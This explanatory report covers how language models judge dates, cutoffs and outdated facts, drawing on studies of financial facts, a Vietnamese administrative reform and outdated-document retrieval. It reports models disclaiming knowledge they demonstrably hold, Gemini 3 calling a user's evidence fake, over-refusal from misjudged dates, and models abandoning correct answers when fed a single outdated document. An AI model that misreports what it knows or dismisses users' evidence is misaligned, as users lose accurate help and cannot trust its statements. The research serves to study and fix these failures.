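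A model can therefore learn what to say about the date without changing how it uses dates elsewhere. This may help explain why GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model. A newer model could pick up that date from text about earlier assistants.

Putting a year in the system prompt had a similarly uneven effect. In a small OLMo2 model trained to use such a line, it correctly changed the year the model stated in 94.6% of 351 trials, but the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7%. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 100% and 53%. Editing the model's internal numbers could change either year, but an edit that changed one barely changed the other. Tests of the model's internals also suggest two separate processes, because the year in the prompt determined the tense through a consistent route, while the direct answer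 had no such route across different wordings.

### Facts that a model knows but disclaims

A model that misjudges the date of its own knowledge may also misjudge what it knows from a particular month. Qian and colleagues tested this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 American facts, each tied to a date between 1999 and 2026, covering monthly economic statistics, the share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. They wanted to know whether analysts can safely test a model's forecasts on past events, since the test means little if the model already knows what happened.

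Each fact produces four multiple-choice questions. For inflation in June 2023, the possible answers are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%:

1. The first question simply asks for the figure.
2. The second asks the model to recall it and to choose between claiming to know it and saying that it is guessing.
3. The third asks it to predict the figure, and to say whether it already knows the outcome.
4. The fourth repeats the third but tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023.

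Some facts are easy to guess. Repeating the previous month's figure would correctly answer 47% of the numerical questions, so the researchers excluded the questions that could be answered this way when they measured knowledge. They also gave equal weight to interest rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates, because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months. This left 1,340 "controlled" facts, of which a model would get about 27% right by guessing.

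| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it said it didn't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 knew far more than it claimed, while the two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts and did little better than guessing. The first two columns are not strictly comparable, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts, including the easy ones. The last two columns give clearer evidence. GPT-5 was right more often when it claimed to know a fact, but its denials were a poor guide to what it didn't know.

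Part of that difference comes from facts after GPT-5's cutoff, which it nearly always disclaimed and often got wrong. Among facts from the same period, its accuracy was 18 percentage points higher on those it claimed to know than on those it disclaimed. GPT-5 was right about 75% of the facts it disclaimed from before its measured cutoff. If it knew some of these and guessed the rest with the usual 27% accuracy, it knew about two-thirds of them.

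The denials could still be reasonable. The test doesn't set how sure a model should be before it chooses "I know this value", and picking a figure from four options is easier than producing it unaided. A model that is 75% sure might honestly say it doesn't know. But a user who reads "I don't know" would not expect the model to have such a good chance of being right, and could lose a useful answer.

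The gap between what a model claimed to know and what it got right depended heavily on the kind of fact. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. Its claims about interest-rate decisions were much closer to its accuracy. Exact prices may look like something a model shouldn't know, even when it does.

#### When the claims end

Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge ended and when its claims to knowledge ended. They set the threshold for knowledge halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. A model that got 67% of those facts right would have a threshold of 47%. Its knowledge would end in the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above that threshold. Its claims would end when it claimed knowledge less than half as often as it did for facts from 2015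 to 2020.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff given by the model | Stated cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | First quarter of 2023 | Second quarter of 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Second quarter of 2021 | First quarter of 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

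Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know facts from as late as seven quarters after its measured knowledge ended. GPT-5 identified its own cutoff almost exactly, but it was unreliable at judging which individual facts it knew from before then.

The estimates depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, Llama's gap stays at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grows from one quarter to six. The estimates also apply only to American financial facts. In the test by Pęzik and colleagues, Llama's knowledge of news extended about two years later, perhaps because many more people write about a major news story than about one company's share price at the end of a month.

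#### Telling a model to answer from the past

Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date reduced its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. For example, GPT-5 said that it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but "guessed" the correct figure, $55.51. When told that it was still December 2020, it "predicted" the same figure. Claims of prior knowledge also fell from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o and from 63% to zero for Llama-3.3-70B, again with almost no change in accuracy. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they rose from 37% to 46%.

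The instruction changed the models' statements about their knowledge but did not remove the knowledge. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) uses a stronger prompt, which instructs the model to assume it never learned about later events and to list relevant dated facts before it answers.

Developers could instead train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Qian and colleagues tested 11 small models of this kind, but the models scored between 25% and 30% for periods both before and after their cutoffs. They knew too little for the test to show where their knowledge ended.

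### Old answers from models that know the new one

A model can also make the opposite mistake and state an old fact plainly even though it has learned the new one. Phan and Nguyen (2026) studied this in *ViAdminShift*, using a Vietnamese reform that took effect on 1 July 2025. The reform reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts, and merged or renamed nearly all its wards and communes. Binh Duong province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City.

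The researchers first tested 67 models for knowledge of the reform by mentioning it in questions about old addresses. At least 20 had that knowledge, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. When the same questions didn't mention the reform, 14 of these 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. Adding "as of" and a month after the reform to the question raised six models to 100%, so the newer fact was already available to them.

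Some models handled the conflict better than others. In 70% of its answers, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province and added that it had changed, which at least alerts the reader. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone in 52%. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province in 51% of cases without reasoning, but in only 9% with reasoning, when it often named both provinces with the old one first.

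A model might answer a question about an old address with the old province because the person asking may want to know where the address used to be. The researchers therefore also asked about wards by their new names, choosing names that had existed before the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then usually put the new province first. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of these wards and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49%, so the wording of the question explains only some of the outdated answers.

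A model can also know about a change without knowing its details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could name the successor of every province that had merged into another. But even when told about the reform, they named the correct new ward for only 40%, 65% and 46% of the renamed wards, respectively, although blank answers may have lowered these figures. A model could therefore tell a user about the reform and still write the wrong address.

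The problem is smaller in some other tests. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) looked at cases where four open models could produce a newer fact when given a date. Without the date, they preferred the older fact in 4.1% to 10.3% of these cases. The models that knew about the Vietnamese reform may have used the old map so much more often because the reform was recent when they were trained, and they had been trained on decades of text about the old provinces.

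### Why an outdated fact is harder to flag than a gap

A gap in a model's knowledge often shows up in its confidence signals. An outdated fact usually doesn't, because the model did learn it. The signals estimate only the first part of this calculation:

chance of being right today = chance of being right at the date of the data × chance of no change since

Suppose a model is 99% sure of a rule, and rules of this kind have a 10% chance of changing each year. If its information is one year old, the chance that its answer is still right is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. If the information is three years old, the chance falls to 0.99 × 0.9³, or about 72%. The model's confidence signals would be the same in both cases because its memory of the rule is the same.

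To make the adjustment, the model needs to know how often such facts change, today's date, and the date of its information. The last is hard to know even for a model that gives its cutoff correctly, because its knowledge of a particular rule may come from much older pages. If it treats three-year-old information as one year old, it will be too confident by about 17 percentage points. Adding a date to the answer doesn't help if the date is wrong. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked when the boxer George Foreman died, replies that he "is still alive as of 2025", although he died in March of that year.

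Training for calibration may not correct this, because developers compare the model's confidence with an answer key that reflects what was true when it was written. A model trained in 2024 would have scored well for giving the old British deposit limit with 99% confidence.

A model asked "Who was shot on 4 December 2024?" can compare the date with its cutoff and decline to answer, but some questions give no hint that time matters. Pęzik and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly and without giving a date, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. Its answer relied on outdated American thresholds, which were less protective, and didn't mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The answer also didn't warn that its information might be out of date.

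If the model has learned both the old fact and the new one, including a date in the question may be enough to make it answer with the new one. If the fact changed after the model's training data ended, the model can only search or warn that this kind of fact might have changed.

If a model warns that a fact may be out of date whenever it could conceivably have changed, most of its warnings will be unnecessary. But if it warns only about things that change often, such as prices, legal limits and office holders, it will miss rarer changes. For example, it would probably not have flagged the province in a Vietnamese address.

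## How do products tell the model and the user how old the information is?

A model can warn that an answer may be out of date only if it has today's date and at least an approximate training cutoff. Training cannot supply today's date, and many models misstate their cutoff, so people have to provide both. Developers publish cutoffs, operators put dates in the system prompt, and the model or the interface may then pass some of this information on to the user. A date can change or disappear at each step.

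### Published cutoff dates

Anthropic gives June 2026 as both the reliable knowledge cutoff and the training data cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it gives February 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and July 2025 as the training data cutoff, but the help page lists only the July date. The system prompt that Anthropic published for Haiku 4.5 in its apps gives the end of January 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff.

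Suppose a Haiku 4.5 user asks about something that happened in May 2025. According to the help page, the model's training data run until July, so they should cover the event. But according to the system prompt the model is given, it can't answer reliably about anything after January. The user may get a reply that the event is too recent, check the help page, and conclude that the model is malfunctioning.

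Models on sale at the same time can also have very different cutoffs. The comparison Anthropic published with Fable 5.1 listed reliable cutoffs of June 2026 for Fable 5.1, May 2026 for Opus 5, January 2026 for Sonnet 5 and February 2025 for Haiku 4.5. Someone who switched from the most capable model to the cheapest moved to one whose knowledge ended 16 months earlier. The Claude apps let users switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the system prompt for Fable 5.1 states that earlier messages giving another cutoff may be accurate. A single cutoff date at the top of such a conversation would be wrong for some of the answers.

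The gap has since closed for Anthropic's newer models. The company's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It refers readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub for the separate reliable and training dates, but the training data entries there for the three 5.5 models describe the kinds of source and give no dates.

A published cutoff also becomes less informative over time, because the date stays the same while the model's knowledge gets older. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least 1 September 2027, when even its newest knowledge will be 14 months old.

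Stuff's *Here’s the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong* gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced. It reports that Google's Gemini has no strict cutoff because Google updates the underlying model regularly, and that its core training data run to early 2026. Each version of Gemini still has a cutoff, however, so a user needs to know which version gave the answer.

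### The date clause in Claude's system prompt

Few users read these pages, so the system prompt matters more. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, gives the end of June 2026 as the reliable cutoff. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to answer "the way a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" if they were talking to someone from the current date, which the software fills in.

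The comparison with a person helps the model use the two dates. In a conversation on 5 December 2026, the imagined expert has heard no news for just over five months. If the user asks who holds a certain office, the expert would name the last officeholder they knew of and add that this might have changed. Under the clause, Claude should do the same and also point the user to web search. If the user mentions a resignation in October, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it unless it can search.

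The clause also covers facts that are uncertain for reasons other than their age. If Claude gives a web address, name or specific figure that it can't verify, it should say so. If it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know.

Claude's instructions are to mention its cutoff only when relevant, but also to warn the user "wherever its knowledge could be superseded". Almost anything except history and arithmetic could be superseded. The same prompt includes an instruction to keep caveats brief, so in practice the model has to judge which facts are likely enough to have changed to need a warning. A question about the current prime minister is an easy case. A saver who asks how much of their money is protected may get no warning, unless the model takes into account that governments and regulators revise such limits.

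The imagined expert is also better informed than the model. Someone who follows the news closely in June 2026 knows what happened in May, whereas a model usually knows less about the period just before its cutoff. The clause therefore gives the model only the minimum age of its information. On 5 December, the information in an answer from memory is at least five months old, but it could come from a page written in 2019.

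#### How the clause has changed

In the 2025 prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the current date appeared twice, once near the beginning and once in the cutoff clause. In the Fable 5.1 prompt it appears once, a few lines from the end. Willison points out that this makes sense for caching. A provider can store the work of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse it as long as that text stays the same, so a date at the top would force the system to reprocess everything after it whenever the date changed. Anthropic charges developers $10 per million tokens of new input to Fable 5.1 and $0.25 per million tokens read from the cache.

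The two 2025 prompts also differed from each other. Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to give its latest information, warn that things might have changed and suggest that the user turn on web search. It told Sonnet 4.5 to search without asking permission, and to be especially careful to do so for deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. The first approach relies on the user to turn on search, while the second can spare the user an outdated answer if the question looks like news.

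Operators can also write newer facts into the prompt. Both 2025 prompts included the result of the November 2024 American presidential election and the January 2025 inauguration. Those events fell just before the models' reliable cutoff, so Anthropic may have doubted that the models knew them well enough. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, has almost the same date clause as Fable 5.1, with a cutoff of May 2026. It adds a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July. The notice includes the caveats that Claude has no other source for these events and that there may have been later developments.

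This works for a few events that many users will ask about, but nobody could list every changed deposit limit, bus timetable and drug label this way. The notices also need updating.

### Programming interfaces without a date

According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompts in its apps do not apply to its programming interface, or API, so a developer who builds a savings adviser on the API has to supply the current date. Otherwise, the model has to guess the year from its training or from clues in the conversation, and it may treat a two-year-old rule as new.

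Less is public about how ChatGPT and the Gemini app receive the date. For other ways of running models, Phan and Nguyen cite research by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues on chat templates, the fixed patterns that software uses to arrange a conversation before the model reads it. The templates of Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss insert the current date, and so do some API providers. An operator may never see the inserted date, but when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only that date, scores on tests unrelated to dates moved by up to 14 percentage points.

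Phan and Nguyen found that the practice can vary between models on the same service. They tested models through a reseller, a company that offers many developers' models through one interface. GPT-5.5 gave the current date in all seven of their checks, although they had not supplied it, while GPT-6 did not. They advise operators to test each service they use and read the template, since an assistant that handles dates well with one provider may handle them badly with another.

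### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had early access to Google's Gemini 3, told the model that the year was 2025. The model insisted that it was still 2024. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it replied that he was trying to trick it with fakes.

This happened because the model's training data ended in 2024 and Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Without search, the model had only the user's evidence, which a model trained to be wary of false claims has some reason to doubt. Once he turned on search, Gemini 3 found current pages itself, accepted the date and apologised.

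Many people found the exchange funny, but the same mistake could matter to someone asking about a new law or a recent death. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Karpathy when they warn that a model that misjudges its dates may refuse too often. Claude is instructed to neither confirm nor deny later events, which addresses this failure. A model that follows this instruction wouldn't accuse the user of making up the year, though it might still be unable to help with a question about 2025.

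Either a date in the system prompt or a working search tool would probably have prevented the argument. But a model can state today's date correctly and still answer from outdated information.

### Old place names despite a current date

Phan and Nguyen tested models on Vietnam's administrative reform of July 2025. When a question about an old address had no date, 14 of the models that knew about the reform gave only the old province in 14% to 100% of their answers.

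The researchers then put the current date in different places and asked about 80 wards, which are small local districts, without naming the old province. The table gives the share of answers that contained only the old province when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Where the date appeared | Answers with only the old province |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 78% to 100% |
| In the system prompt, as today's date | 68% to 100% for ten of 12 models; 31% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
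| In an earlier turn, or as the result from a date tool | 69% to 99% |
| In the question, as "as of" and the month | 10% to 86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Most operators would put the date in the system prompt, where it made little difference to most models. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as the current date, but a date in the question as the period the question is about. If so, a model could treat late 2026 as the current date and still interpret a question about an old address as a question about the old map.

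Reasoning helped some models more than others. With today's date in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province in 70% to 78% of their answers, while Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 90%. Claude Opus 5.5 named both provinces but almost always put the old one first, which could mislead a delivery company whose software reads only the first province listed. When the question included "as of", seven of eight reasoning models never gave the old province alone.

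Giving models a tool that returned the date did not help much either. When Phan and Nguyen offered the tool to six models without an instruction to use it, five never did. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions but gave the old province every time.

The obvious fix is to add the date to each question automatically. This should cost little because the date would come after the stored part of the prompt, but it can cause new errors. The dated wording led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to assign some wards that the reform had left in place to a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on these wards by 18 to 28 points. Users can also add a time cue themselves. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the Vietnamese word for "currently" worked as well as a date.

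The pattern is clear, but the exact figures are less certain. The researchers planned the placement tests after seeing their first results, ran most of them only once, and tested only one reform, in one language. Adding a plain system prompt alone moved some individual results by up to 45 points. The tests also gave the date in a single sentence, so they don't show how Fable 5.1 behaves with the longer clause that Anthropic wrote for its apps.

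### What search solves and what it adds

When a fact has changed since training, search can supply the new fact, while a date can only prompt a warning. Seven small models that did not know about the Vietnamese reform answered about a third of Phan and Nguyen's full set of questions correctly from memory. When given a passage written after the reform, they answered 71% to 98% of a sample correctly.

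However, the model first has to search. Stuff calls search a patch that works only if the AI decides to use it, and that decision is hardest when the user most needs a search. "Who won yesterday's match?" obviously requires one, but "Is my £100,000 safe in one bank?" looks like a question about a stable rule, and a model that confidently remembers the old limit has no sign that it is out of date.

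Operators can take some of these decisions away from the model. Anthropic does this in the Opus 5 prompt for doses of children's over-the-counter medicines. If search is available, Claude must find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it must give no number from memory and refer the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. A similar rule for deposit limits and tax thresholds would catch the savings error, but it would also slow the answer. Someone has to think of each subject in advance to write a rule for it.

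Search can return old pages as well as new ones. When Phan and Nguyen gave the small models an old passage alongside the new one, 14% to 30% of the answers were outdated, compared with 2% to 19% with the new passage alone. Printing each passage's date above it improved the results by at most four percentage points. Five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers only 0% to 5% of the time, but they also differed from the others in size or developer, so prior knowledge may not fully explain the difference. Most of the new passages came from a tidy template, and the researchers expect worse results on real web pages, which are messier.

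### When an old document overrides a right answer

An outdated page can also make a model wrong about something it would otherwise have got right. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had been reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. In one case, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled the long-standing doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies. The researchers first asked each model the question without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with one document that supported the old answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

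When given a plainly labelled document and no instruction to trust it, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its right answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. The figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge. Operators often write such instructions for a good reason, because they want the assistant to use the company's current documents and not its memory. But the instruction also makes the assistant more likely to follow outdated documents that nobody has removed.

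Outdated documents also misled more capable models. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document led it to abandon 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When four open models were tested with the instruction, the rates ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine. The models followed matching up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so they could use documents well but were poor at deciding which ones to use.

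These rates are probably higher than they would be for a product that searches the web. The "document" was a single sentence giving a year and a recommended approach, with no newer source to compare it with. A search normally returns several pages, some of which may conflict. In the tests with the instruction, the label also described the old document as "most current", although a separate experiment found that this wording made no detectable difference when the instruction was included.

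Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how often it finds a current page. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time from memory, follows current documents correctly 98% of the time, and loses a third of its right answers when the document is old. If *d* is the share of documents that are current, and old documents never correct a mistake, its accuracy with retrieval is

0.98*d* + 0.8 × (2/3) × (1 − *d*)

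This is above 80% only when *d* is above about 60%. If an instruction to follow the document raises the loss to 70%, at least 76% of the documents must be current. For a model that is right 95% of the time, at least 91% must be current even without the instruction. As models learn more, a larger share of the documents must be current, or retrieval will make their answers worse.

### Publication dates and validity

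Showing models the date of each document, without further explanation, changed their answers only slightly when Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals of guidance. They kept the old document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. When the prompt also explained when the old guidance stopped applying, the large Qwen model made all 50 required switches, and the large Llama model made 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

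The deposit limit shows why a publication date isn't enough. A 2017 page that gave the limit as £85,000 was still correct in November 2025, but a page published on 30 November 2025 with the same figure was wrong the next day. Trusting the newest page would have meant using the £120,000 limit up to two weeks early, because the Bank of England announced it before it took effect. Readers need to know the period for which a rule applies, such as "£85,000 until 30 November 2025, then £120,000", and many pages don't give those dates.

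Dates can still help a search system choose among pages. Ahmed and colleagues built a method that ranks documents by both relevance and recency, and gave it one current document and two outdated ones for each question. When the dates were accurate, the method reduced the share of right answers lost by the models, with reductions of 4.6 to 10 points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

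When a product shows a date beside a source, readers may not know whether it is the date the page was first published, last edited or last copied by the search system. A retailer can change the copyright year at the bottom of a page without checking the advice above it. If the label is only "2026", a reader could mistake a fresh copy of an old page for fresh information. "Published 2017, rule checked December 2026" would be more useful, but someone would have to check the rule.

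### What the law requires

Two sets of rules require developers to publish information about the dates of their training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that people in the state can use to post a summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the period in which the data were collected, a notice if collection is continuing, and the dates when the datasets were first used in development.

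In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for the summaries of training content required by the EU's AI Act. In it, the Commission asks providers of general-purpose models to state the month and year of their latest data collection and whether they continue to train the model on new data. For data gathered by web crawlers, it also asks for the period of collection.

These dates show when the data was collected, not how old the information is. A crawler that visited a page in 2026 may have copied advice written in 2009. A developer could fill in every field accurately and still have a model that gives an old tax threshold. Neither set of rules requires developers to test what the model knows about each period.

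The rules also don't require anyone to show the date to the person reading an answer. Developers can comply by publishing a web page or document that journalists, researchers and copyright owners will read but most users won't. The summaries might help users indirectly, because an operator could use them to choose a model or write a better date clause, but neither text requires operators to do so.

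### Do users act on a displayed cutoff?

Some users want to see the cutoff date. In *User concerns about ChatGPT's outdated information*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that ChatGPT missed a change of president and asks OpenAI to disclose the cutoff whenever an answer may be outdated. One complaint doesn't show how common this wish is, or whether this user would check more answers if OpenAI disclosed the cutoff.

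No published experiment appears to have tested whether people act on a displayed cutoff date. The experiments on hedges, labels and links are only a rough guide, because they mostly concern whether the model has learned something, while a cutoff concerns whether the world has changed since that date.

A cutoff also leaves the reader more to do than a hedge does. Someone who sees "knowledge cutoff: June 2025" under an answer about savings has to work out how long ago that was, realise that deposit limits change, and then look for a newer figure. "£85,000 as of June 2025" attaches the date to the figure that might be wrong. "This limit can change, so check the compensation scheme's website" gives a reason to check and a place to do it. These more specific versions seem likely to work better, but the model has to identify which figure might be out of date, whereas a product can print its cutoff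 without relying on the model.

A good experiment would show these versions to different groups, with a figure that is current in half of the cases and outdated in the rest, and measure which figures people accept and which they check. It should also vary the age of the information. Readers should be far more wary of "As of June 2025" in March 2026 than in July 2025, and a test that used only one of those dates could not show whether they notice the difference.
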